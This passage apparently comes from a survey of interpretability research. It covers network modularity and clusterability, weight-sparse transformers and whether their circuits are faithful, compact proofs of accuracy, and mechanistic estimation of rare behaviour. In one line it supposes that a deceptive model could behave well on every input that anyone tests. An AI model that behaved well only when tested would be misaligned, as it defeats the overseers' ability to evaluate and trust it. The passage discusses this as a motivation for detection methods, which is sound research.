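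Trained networks were often more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves, especially if they were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. In smaller convolutional networks, pruning weak connections didn't improve clusterability relative to shuffled versions. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier study by the same group, found that results also varied with the data. Every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled versions. Only one of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs was, and five were less clusterable than all of their shuffled versions.

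To see where the clusters come from, Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digits side by side. Some networks had to add the two digits (keeping only the last digit of the sum), so they could process the halves separately before combining them. Others always saw two examples of the same digit and had to name it. Relative to their shuffled versions, the adding networks were more clusterable than the others, as expected if clusters come from separate computations, but their n-cut itself was no lower.

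A cluster is only useful to a reader if it also does something recognizable. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) reports tests of this on groups of neurons found by clustering. Some, but not all, groups mattered to the network's performance and responded consistently to particular features of the input. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes image classifiers as often highly clusterable and locally specialized.

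Beating a shuffled network is a low bar, though, because most of a network's connections can still cross between clusters. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured how much stays inside. They divided the inputs and outputs of one weight matrix into $k$ matching clusters and computed

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} W_{ij}^2}.$$

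A completely modular matrix has $C = 1$, and a random one divided into $k$ equal clusters has a $C$ of about $1/k$. With two clusters, a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached at most 0.6 and the small language model Pythia-70m scored 0.60, compared with 0.5 by chance. With four clusters, Pythia-70m scored 0.24, slightly below the chance level of about 0.25. Golechha and colleagues call such clusters "highly enmeshed", so none of them could be studied alone.

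### Looking for better axes

The neurons may also be the wrong units to cluster. Suppose a layer computes

$$y_1 = 5x_1 + 4x_2, \qquad y_2 = 4x_1 + 5x_2.$$

With $x_1$ and $y_1$ in one cluster and $x_2$ and $y_2$ in the other, $C$ is 50/82, or 0.61. But $y_1 + y_2 = 9(x_1 + x_2)$ and $y_1 - y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, so the layer has two completely separate parts, one for the sum and one for the difference. A ReLU after the layer could mix them again, because it acts on each neuron separately.

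In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues looked for a way to uncover such structure. A network is degenerate to the extent that its parameters can change without affecting its loss. For example, if two neurons always produce the same number, a later neuron that takes them as inputs gives the same output with weights 3 and 1 as with weights 4 and 0. The second pair of weights removes a connection without changing what the network computes, so a graph of the weights can contain connections that the computation doesn't need.

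Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues proposed describing the network in a way that doesn't depend on such arbitrary choices, and expected this description to have fewer interactions. They also gave a heuristic argument that modular networks are more degenerate than others. Since training tends to favor degenerate solutions, it might favor modular ones too.

The Local Interaction Basis, a practical method from Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), gives each layer new axes. It first drops directions in which the activations don't vary. It then computes how the next layer's activations respond to small changes in this layer's, aligns the axes with the directions that affect the next layer most, and drops those that don't affect it. Finally, it scales each axis by its importance for later computation. The result is a graph of features and their interactions.

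On a network trained on modular addition and one trained on CIFAR-10, this graph had more relevant features and sparser interactions than one based on principal component analysis, which considers only how the activations vary. On language models, the method made no substantial difference to sparsity or interpretability, and Bushnaq and his coauthors concluded that it wasn't applicable to these models in its current form. Superposition is one possible reason, because a layer with 768 dimensions has at most 768 axes in any basis, however many features it represents. Parameter decomposition, which several of the same researchers turned to next, doesn't have this limit.

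### Putting neurons in space

If ordinary training doesn't produce clean modules, researchers can try to train for them. One approach comes from the brain, where long connections between neurons use energy. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) reviews simulations in which networks that had to limit their connections became modular.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) used this idea in brain-inspired modular training. They gave every neuron a position in space and added a penalty for long connections to the training loss. In its simplest form the penalty is

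$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between neurons $i$ and $j$. Gradient descent can shrink a long connection but can't move a neuron, so every few hundred steps the method also swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens their connections. Suppose a neuron at position 0 reads an input at position 10, and a neuron at position 10 reads an input at position 0, each with weight 2. Their incoming connections cost $40\lambda$. If the two neurons trade places and keep their connections, the cost falls to zero and the network computes the same function.

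The resulting networks look tidy in diagrams. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tests whether the training also helps an automated search for circuits. The search runs a digit classifier on an 8 and on a 3, copies activations from one run into the other, and keeps the neurons that most affect the difference. These should be the ones that detect closed circles. The paper uses other pairs of digits to look for a circuit that detects straight lines.

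| Training method | Mismatch with full network, circles | Mismatch with full network, lines | Circuit sparsity, circles | Search time, circles (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% | 95.4 |
| Penalty on the size of the weights only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% | 94.3 |
| Brain-inspired modular training | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% | 93.8 |

Modular training made the circuit search less than 2% faster, although Nainani concludes that it makes circuit discovery significantly more efficient. The search tests every neuron however the network is wired, so changing the wiring can't save much time. The circuits did get sparser and matched the full network better. But penalizing large weights alone produced most of that gain, and for straight lines the full method's remaining advantage was well within the margin of error. Swapping neurons also raised the memory needed for training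 by almost half. These results all come from small digit classifiers, so there is little evidence that the spatial layout itself helps.

### Rewarding separate clusters

Golechha and colleagues took a more direct route and added their measure to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual prediction loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight on clusterability. They give $\lambda$ as 40 in one place and 20 in another, and report that the results were stable across values. They fixed the clusters in advance as equal blocks of neighboring neurons, because starting from a more careful clustering made no lasting difference. Two passes through the fine-tuning data were enough to change Pythia-70m almost completely.

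| Clusters | $C$ by chance | $C$ before | $C$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

A one-layer transformer could become completely clusterable and still solve modular addition. Its embeddings had much the same wave pattern that Nanda and colleagues found in an ordinary network, which suggests it learned the same algorithm.

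To measure circuits, Golechha and colleagues removed connections from a CIFAR-10 network until only those needed to recognize one kind of object remained. When the network was trained without the clusterability loss, these circuits had 61% more parameters on average. By the paper's count, only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connect different clusters, so the loss can't have made the circuits smaller just by deleting those weights. It must also have changed how the rest of the network was organized.

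They also hoped that each cluster would specialize in a task, but the results were disappointing. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was enough to recognize trucks, and the network couldn't recognize them without it. But clusters in the ordinary network also specialized in particular objects. In a version of the language model Gemma fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters didn't specialize by topic with or without the loss, and the clustered model performed worse. The GPT-2 results are unclear because the main text and an appendix give opposite interpretations of the same measurement.

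The loss has no term for tasks, so perhaps the lack of specialization shouldn't be surprising. If every cluster contained its own small truck, ship and bird detectors, and no weights crossed between clusters, $C$ would be 1 even though no cluster specialized in one class. Weak interaction between parts therefore doesn't guarantee that each part has a purpose someone can name. Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked at the wrong level of detail and that specialization could still exist at another.

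### Transformers with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code without dividing the network into groups. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights during training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

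A sparse network isn't necessarily modular in the sense of $Q$ or the n-cut. For example, a large random network in which every node has three links usually has no good division into weakly connected halves. But in a sparse network each neuron has few neighbors, so a person can trace a behavior through it without following thousands of connections at each step. Sparsity also makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

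Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well, learning which nodes to remove and freezing those nodes at their average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense (ordinary) models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

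One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another distinguishes the two kinds, with a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching mark. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine that the task uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

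Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This should fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In 10 tokens, two opening brackets average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so the circuit can distinguish them. But two opening brackets in 20 tokens also average 0.1, so the circuit will treat the nested list as a flat one. The full model did make this mistake. Gao and colleagues could also fool the model with an unmatched bracket in a comment. Correctly predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs is much better evidence for an explanation than fitting the examples used to find it.

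Gao and colleagues examined only three tasks this closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each. The bracket circuit was less tidy than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same capability, both to train and to run. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

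Here too, compression and modularity favor different networks. Locating each of one million nonzero weights takes about 8.1 bits among 100 million possible positions and about 11.4 bits among a billion. The wider network therefore has a longer description, even though each of its behaviors involves a smaller circuit.

Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses larger models, with about 416 million parameters, but makes them at most 90% sparse, which leaves roughly 42 million nonzero weights. Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits in a comment on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), the forum post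 that announced the work. His concern was that a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

### Do the small circuits belong to the model?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but on the third the advantage was smaller and less consistent. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the full model does and found several reasons to doubt that they did.

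Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence with "when" if it mentions a girl and "is" if it mentions a boy. The model had no reason to have learned this, but the pruning method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right over 95% of the time. The ordinary version, with "she" and "he", needed about ten nodes. Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

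Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned on sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model couldn't have been using only the second method, because it was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that used only the second method, and these failed on the same-gender sentences.

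These circuits resemble the six subcomponents that were enough to produce "her" in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. One commenter recommended the same remedy, an adversary that chooses which discarded nodes to restore.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The problem may be worse in Drori's experiments than in the original ones because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. This made the circuits smaller, but Drori now suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". The original work did include one check that doesn't depend on pruning. It used the bracket circuit to predict mistakes by the unpruned model, and the predictions were correct.

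In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing tasks or pruning circuits. They removed one nonzero weight at a time and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short Python function to pick out such tokens. To test the function, they put the weight back only where the function returned "true". They counted the weight as interpretable if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and putting it back everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The function also had to return "true" on at most half of the text and work on text the language model hadn't seen.

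By their strictest count, 15% of the nonzero weights passed in the code model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in a sparse model from Drori, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. Sparse training helps, even without pruning. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description of when they matter. Among weights with a large effect on these models' predictions, about a quarter passed.

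### Learning about ordinary models from sparse ones

Companies are unlikely to deploy models like these. If a dense model costs $10 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Gao and colleagues doubt that weight-sparse models will ever reach the frontier. The obvious objection to studying these models is that nobody uses them. A more serious objection is that training may have produced a clean mechanism by ruling out the messy one that an ordinary network would have learned.

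Gao and colleagues reply that dense and sparse models may share the same basic circuits, so researchers can study the sparse ones to learn what to look for in the dense ones. They found that dense models of similar capability also fail on long nested lists, and that largely the same tokens are easy or hard for both kinds of model to predict. These similarities suggest shared circuits, but many ways of counting brackets would get worse as lists grow longer. Even ordinary networks trained on modular addition can learn different algorithms, so similar behavior isn't strong evidence of a shared mechanism.

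They also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention and MLP layer. The training loss rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which switch from one model to the other partway through, for matching the dense model's predictions.

In a test on a four-layer dense model, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, and sending that change across the bridge, made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

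The bridges are the most direct answer to the objection, though Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The experiments support the claim that both models represent the type of quotation mark. They provide less evidence that the connections between features match, which is the main thing sparse weights are meant to reveal. Each bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary is the sparse model's activations, and an ordinary autoencoder can also find directions that change a model's output.

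In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, but the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. To reduce the compute needed, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important behaviors, such as deception or refusal. They haven't yet shown that this works.

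A network built to be readable can also be used to test the methods that researchers apply to ordinary networks. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. This makes the activations sparse instead of the weights, and it takes less compute. The model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as a dense model with the same prediction loss. Its neurons were much easier to describe, scoring 0.87 on automated labeling, compared with 0.61 for the dense model's neurons and 0.5 for guessing.

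Korznikov and colleagues knew which neurons the layer used, so they could check whether other methods found them. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and compared the directions each learned with the directions the neurons write. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. Researchers can't run this comparison on an ordinary language model because they don't know the correct directions.

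However, the test suits transcoders unusually well. The layer they had to imitate keeps its eight largest activations and adds up the matching directions, exactly as the transcoders do. The experiment can therefore show which method better recovers sparse parts that are known to exist, but an ordinary layer may not have such parts.

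## Short proofs and mechanistic estimates of behavior

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to make reliable claims about its behavior. On this view, an explanation should be judged by the guarantee it supports, and being short or modular matters only if it helps establish that guarantee.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small transformers into proofs about their accuracy. Understanding a network helps with proofs that are much shorter than a check of every input but still give a useful bound. Without understanding a small network, one can still prove its exact accuracy by running every possible input and counting the right answers, or prove with no work that its accuracy is at least 0%.

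Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and the argument shows that the bound holds for any weights. The same short argument covers every network of the same design, so Gross and colleagues approximate the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

### The largest of four numbers

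Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task called Max-of-K with K = 4. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The networks' average accuracy is 99.92%.

With a vocabulary of $v$ numbers and sequences of length $k$, there are $v^k$ possible inputs. Here that is 64⁴, or 16.8 million. Adding a fifth number to the sequence multiplies that number by 64, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 16. The brute-force proof for sequences of 20 numbers would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $10^{21}$ times as many as it took to train GPT-3.

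The networks solve the task by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the sequence 50, 48, 48, 48, the 50 therefore gets about 80% of the attention and scores highest as the answer. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

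To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues first used the fact that the attention head outputs a weighted average of what it copies. In the sequence 50, 30, 41, 20, for example, the mixture of 30 and 41 can't interfere with the right answer more than the worse of the two would alone. So if the network is right on sequences such as 50, 30, 30, 20 and 50, 41, 41, 20, it must be right on the mixed one. The proof therefore has to cover only combinations of three values: the largest number, the last number and one other. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 of these, however long the sequence is. The order of the numbers has little effect on the network's output, so the proof can assume the worst order instead of checking each one. This is called the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with $v^3$.

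Even shorter proofs avoid checking combinations of three values. They work because the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its own size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence, where the network gives its answer. The table of attention scores is very close to rank one, with a first singular value about 620 times the second. This allowed Gross and colleagues to group all numbers well below the maximum and assume that the most harmful of them was present.

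Assuming the worst about each part separately can make the bound much looser than necessary, though. Suppose one part of the network contributes $y$ to a score and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 − 10 = −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this gap by moving the average effect of $y$ from one part to the other before taking minimums. This gives exactly 0 in the example, and in the proofs it doubled the bound for about the same number of operations.

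| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations | Accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{k+1}kd$ | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $v^3k^2$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Subcubic | $v^2k^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Subcubic, without moving averages | $v^2k^2 + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |
| Subcubic, with the cheapest check of attention | $v^2k^2 + vd + v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

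Here $d = 32$ is the width of the network's activations. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Gross and colleagues reused it on another 604 networks with longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. For sequences of 20 numbers, it proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes.

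### What the length of a proof measures

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on the 151 networks. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. They also left fewer numbers unexplained. These are the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behavior if the structure assumed in the proof is correct. The brute-force proof assumes no structure, so it needs one number for each possible answer to each sequence, or $64^5 = 2^{30}$ numbers. The relation between proof length and unexplained numbers is partly built in, because the program usually has to compute each number that the explanation leaves open.

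Among proofs of the same kind and length, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to rank one, the networks that the explanation fits best. In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat tightness as a measure of an explanation's accuracy and proof length as a measure of its simplicity.

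Proof length differs from description length, however, because it includes the computation needed to check the explanation against the network. "It attends to larger numbers and copies them" is a short explanation, but checking that a particular network works this way can take two million or 34 million operations, depending on the proof. The one-line program for modular addition would score badly if nobody could show with little computation that the network agrees with it. The metric therefore addresses the main weakness in Panickssery's proposal, the need to show that a rewrite matches the network.

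Like description length, though, proof length only gives an upper limit. A long proof may mean that the network is complicated, or that nobody has found a short proof yet. For example, no proof strategy avoided multiplying out the matrices that do the copying. Gross and colleagues think this is partly because they don't understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through 32 dimensions.

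### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle came from the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. The attention scores are the product of four matrices, each of which is approximately a simple matrix plus a small remainder that looks like random noise. A proof that uses these approximations has to show that the remainders stay small when the matrices are multiplied together.

Suppose every entry of each remainder is 0.1 or −0.1. With 32 dimensions, an entry in the product of the four remainders is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each 0.0001 or −0.0001. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the sum is typically about 0.018. If all the signs agree, it is about 3.3, or 181 times as large. With only two remainders, the worst case is less than six times the typical one, so this ratio grows quickly with each additional matrix.

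Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their worst-case bound on the error in the attention scores was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove became trivial. Multiplying out the matrices would have shown that the errors cancel, but the approximation was meant to avoid that work. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't accumulate.

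This shows that the explanation is lossy. Ablation can show that removing the remainders does little harm, and a researcher might then call them noise and ignore them. But a proof has to cover every value that the explanation allows, including the worst. Bushnaq and colleagues had a similar problem when their adversary turned harmless leftovers into large errors, but a proof has to rule out the bad combinations that an adversary only searches for. If the noise has no structure, the proof gets longer for the same reason that Alice's message does when the network's errors are scattered at random.

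### Modular addition and permutations

Later work applied compact proofs to networks with MLP layers. Nanda and colleagues had worked out what enters and leaves the MLP of their modular addition network, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this step for a similar network that adds modulo 59. They found that its neurons approximately compute the integral

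$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $k$ is one of a few frequencies. The right-hand side has the same form as the scores that the network of Nanda and colleagues gives each possible answer $c$. Students learn to approximate an integral by adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, and here each neuron supplies one rectangle.

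The curve has a limited slope, so it can't move far from the top of a thin rectangle. This gives a bound on the MLP's error that takes one pass through the neurons, instead of a run on each of the 3,481 input pairs. The bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% is enough to show that the explanation captures something real. But the bound is more than ten times the actual error, because Yip and colleagues don't know an efficient way to show how the errors of neighboring rectangles cancel.

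Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to judge between rival explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks learn to combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible permutations, the network must output the result of applying one after the other. Chughtai's and Stander's teams had reached contradictory explanations of how networks do this kind of task. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed, and proposed a more complete explanation that accounts for both sets of observations.

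The proof starts by building an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. This network treats all 14,400 pairs of permutations alike, so a single run shows how far the right answer's score is above every other answer's. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and these differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

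On 100 trained networks, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but its lower bound was near 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor bounds did not fit the explanation. Excluding the known exceptions, the average bound was 91.7%. A proof based on the explanation from Stander's team gave a bound of 0% for every network.

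A good bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bad bound is only weak evidence against it, because the fault may lie in how the explanation was translated into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic choices when translating the rival account. Ablation-style experiments, by contrast, can appear to support a wrong explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments of Stander's team on a network that the team's explanation cannot fit, the results still pointed in the same direction.

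These are all toy networks, and researchers wrote the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this manual work the key bottleneck for larger models. It explores crosscoders, sparse dictionaries that cover several layers at once, as a route to a proof, but leaves the formal proof to later work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates more of the process by using existing software for verifying neural networks. On image models, it finds circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a chosen continuous region of inputs, whereas a compact proof covers the whole range of inputs.

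### An estimate in place of a proof

Gross and colleagues suggested giving up worst-case guarantees and focusing on typical behavior instead. The Alignment Research Center, which had funded their project, was already working on this. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average behavior more accurately than is possible by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

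The main use of mechanistic estimates would be for rare disasters. Suppose a network's output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating this by random testing would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but someone who knows the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

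This argument is heuristic because it assumes independence, which nobody has proved. If someone later points out that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate has to rise to $10^{-12}$. The Alignment Research Center accepts such revisions as part of the method. But the first estimate was too low by a factor of a million, which is the dangerous direction, and a proof would have ruled out that error. A valid compact proof may give a bound too weak to be useful, but it can never overstate the network's accuracy.

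The Alignment Research Center calls such estimates mechanistic, a word it has not formally defined. Roughly, it means never assuming that unchecked cases resemble checked ones. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, illustrates this with the question of how many numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and finds that 60 do. A pollster would estimate 60%. A mechanistic estimator gives each number a 50% chance, independently of the others, and corrects only the 100 cases it has checked, which yields 50.000001%. If the true share were far from half, there should be a reason, which one could give the estimator as advice.

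For a network, this rule is a protection against deception, because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone tests.

The Center's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let $\mu$ be a network's true average output, $\sigma^2$ the variance of its output, and $G$ the estimate. Running $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs and averaging gives a typical squared error of $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. According to the conjecture, there is always an explanation of the network from which a mechanistic estimator can achieve

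$$(G-\mu)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\sigma^2$$

in about the same time. In this form the conjecture has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. The full version therefore requires good estimates, on average, for questions drawn at random from a large family. The Center hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

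This bold conjecture would imply, for example, that one can estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the Center's work, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability that is directly tied to practical value.

### Random networks compared with sampling

In 2025, the Center reported mechanistic algorithms that compete with sampling on several random problems, such as estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. It also had a proof sketch for MLPs with random weights and partial progress on MLPs with one trained layer.

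In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published the full result for random MLPs in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 4 and two independent standard normal inputs. The weighted sum of the inputs is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so the average output after a ReLU is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99. Estimating that average from 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.3.

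This calculation is exact only for the first layer, because a ReLU's outputs no longer follow a bell curve. But each neuron in the next layer adds up hundreds of these outputs, so the sum is nearly bell-shaped again. The algorithm tracks the remaining differences with statistics called cumulants. The first two orders are the averages and covariances, and higher orders measure finer departures from a bell curve. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order $K$, its squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows.

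Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, the best version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, so the evidence for ReLU is experimental. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, using the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The code also often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimized it for the hardware.

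The advantage was larger for rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. An event this rare would fail to appear in 5,695 runs about 99% of the time.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this progress to the goal of beating sampling. The basic algorithm dates from 2022, but its accuracy depends on adjustments that the researchers found only after adopting that goal. Without them, the error stopped falling as networks got wider.

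However, a random network doesn't do anything useful. Its weights are structureless noise, which the compact proofs could not handle but the estimator handles well, because it only has to be right on average. Training adds structure, which can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the present algorithm cannot identify which ones. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, it learned well but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part. Compact proofs currently work on the structured part and these estimates on the random part, but nobody has yet combined them for a trained network of realistic size. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director describes the agenda as an ambitious bet.

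### How this differs from compression

The matching sampling principle allows an explanation to be about as long as the list of the network's parameters, or longer by a constant factor, and doesn't require it to be readable. The Alignment Research Center expects that networks contain mathematical structures too complex for people to understand fully, so it intends its explanations for an algorithm to use. An unreadable explanation consisting of 100 billion numbers could fully serve someone who wants a probability of catastrophe, but it would be useless to Panickssery's reader, who wants to follow the computation, or to someone who wants to edit one behavior by hand.

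The Center uses compression when it tries to define structure. One idea is to describe a distribution from which the network's weights could be a typical random draw. The length of the shortest such description is called the sophistication of the weights. The description resembles the rule in Alice's two-part message, but the estimator doesn't need the second part, because it only needs to know that the weights are typical of that distribution. The Center doesn't think this idea works quite as stated.

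AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned entirely by playing against itself, shows why the shortest description of a network may be the wrong one. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a very short program describes it perfectly. But learning anything about the network from this program would require repeating the training. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a useful explanation might instead be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. Estimating a network's behavior in limited time requires a description that is usable within that time, even if a much shorter one exists.

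The Center also doubts that the finished weights are always enough to find an explanation. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's workings could be hidden in the same way, studying its weights after training would be hopeless. The Center therefore plans to watch training and record new structure as it appears. It has not yet found a nontrivial example of this kind that it fully understands, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

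## Reading the network's own neurons without a decomposition objective

Sparse autoencoders, parameter decomposition and weight-sparse training all start from the belief that people can't understand an ordinary network's neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), an early study of sparse autoencoders, said that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that this belief was wrong, though he had helped find some of the evidence that convinced people of it.

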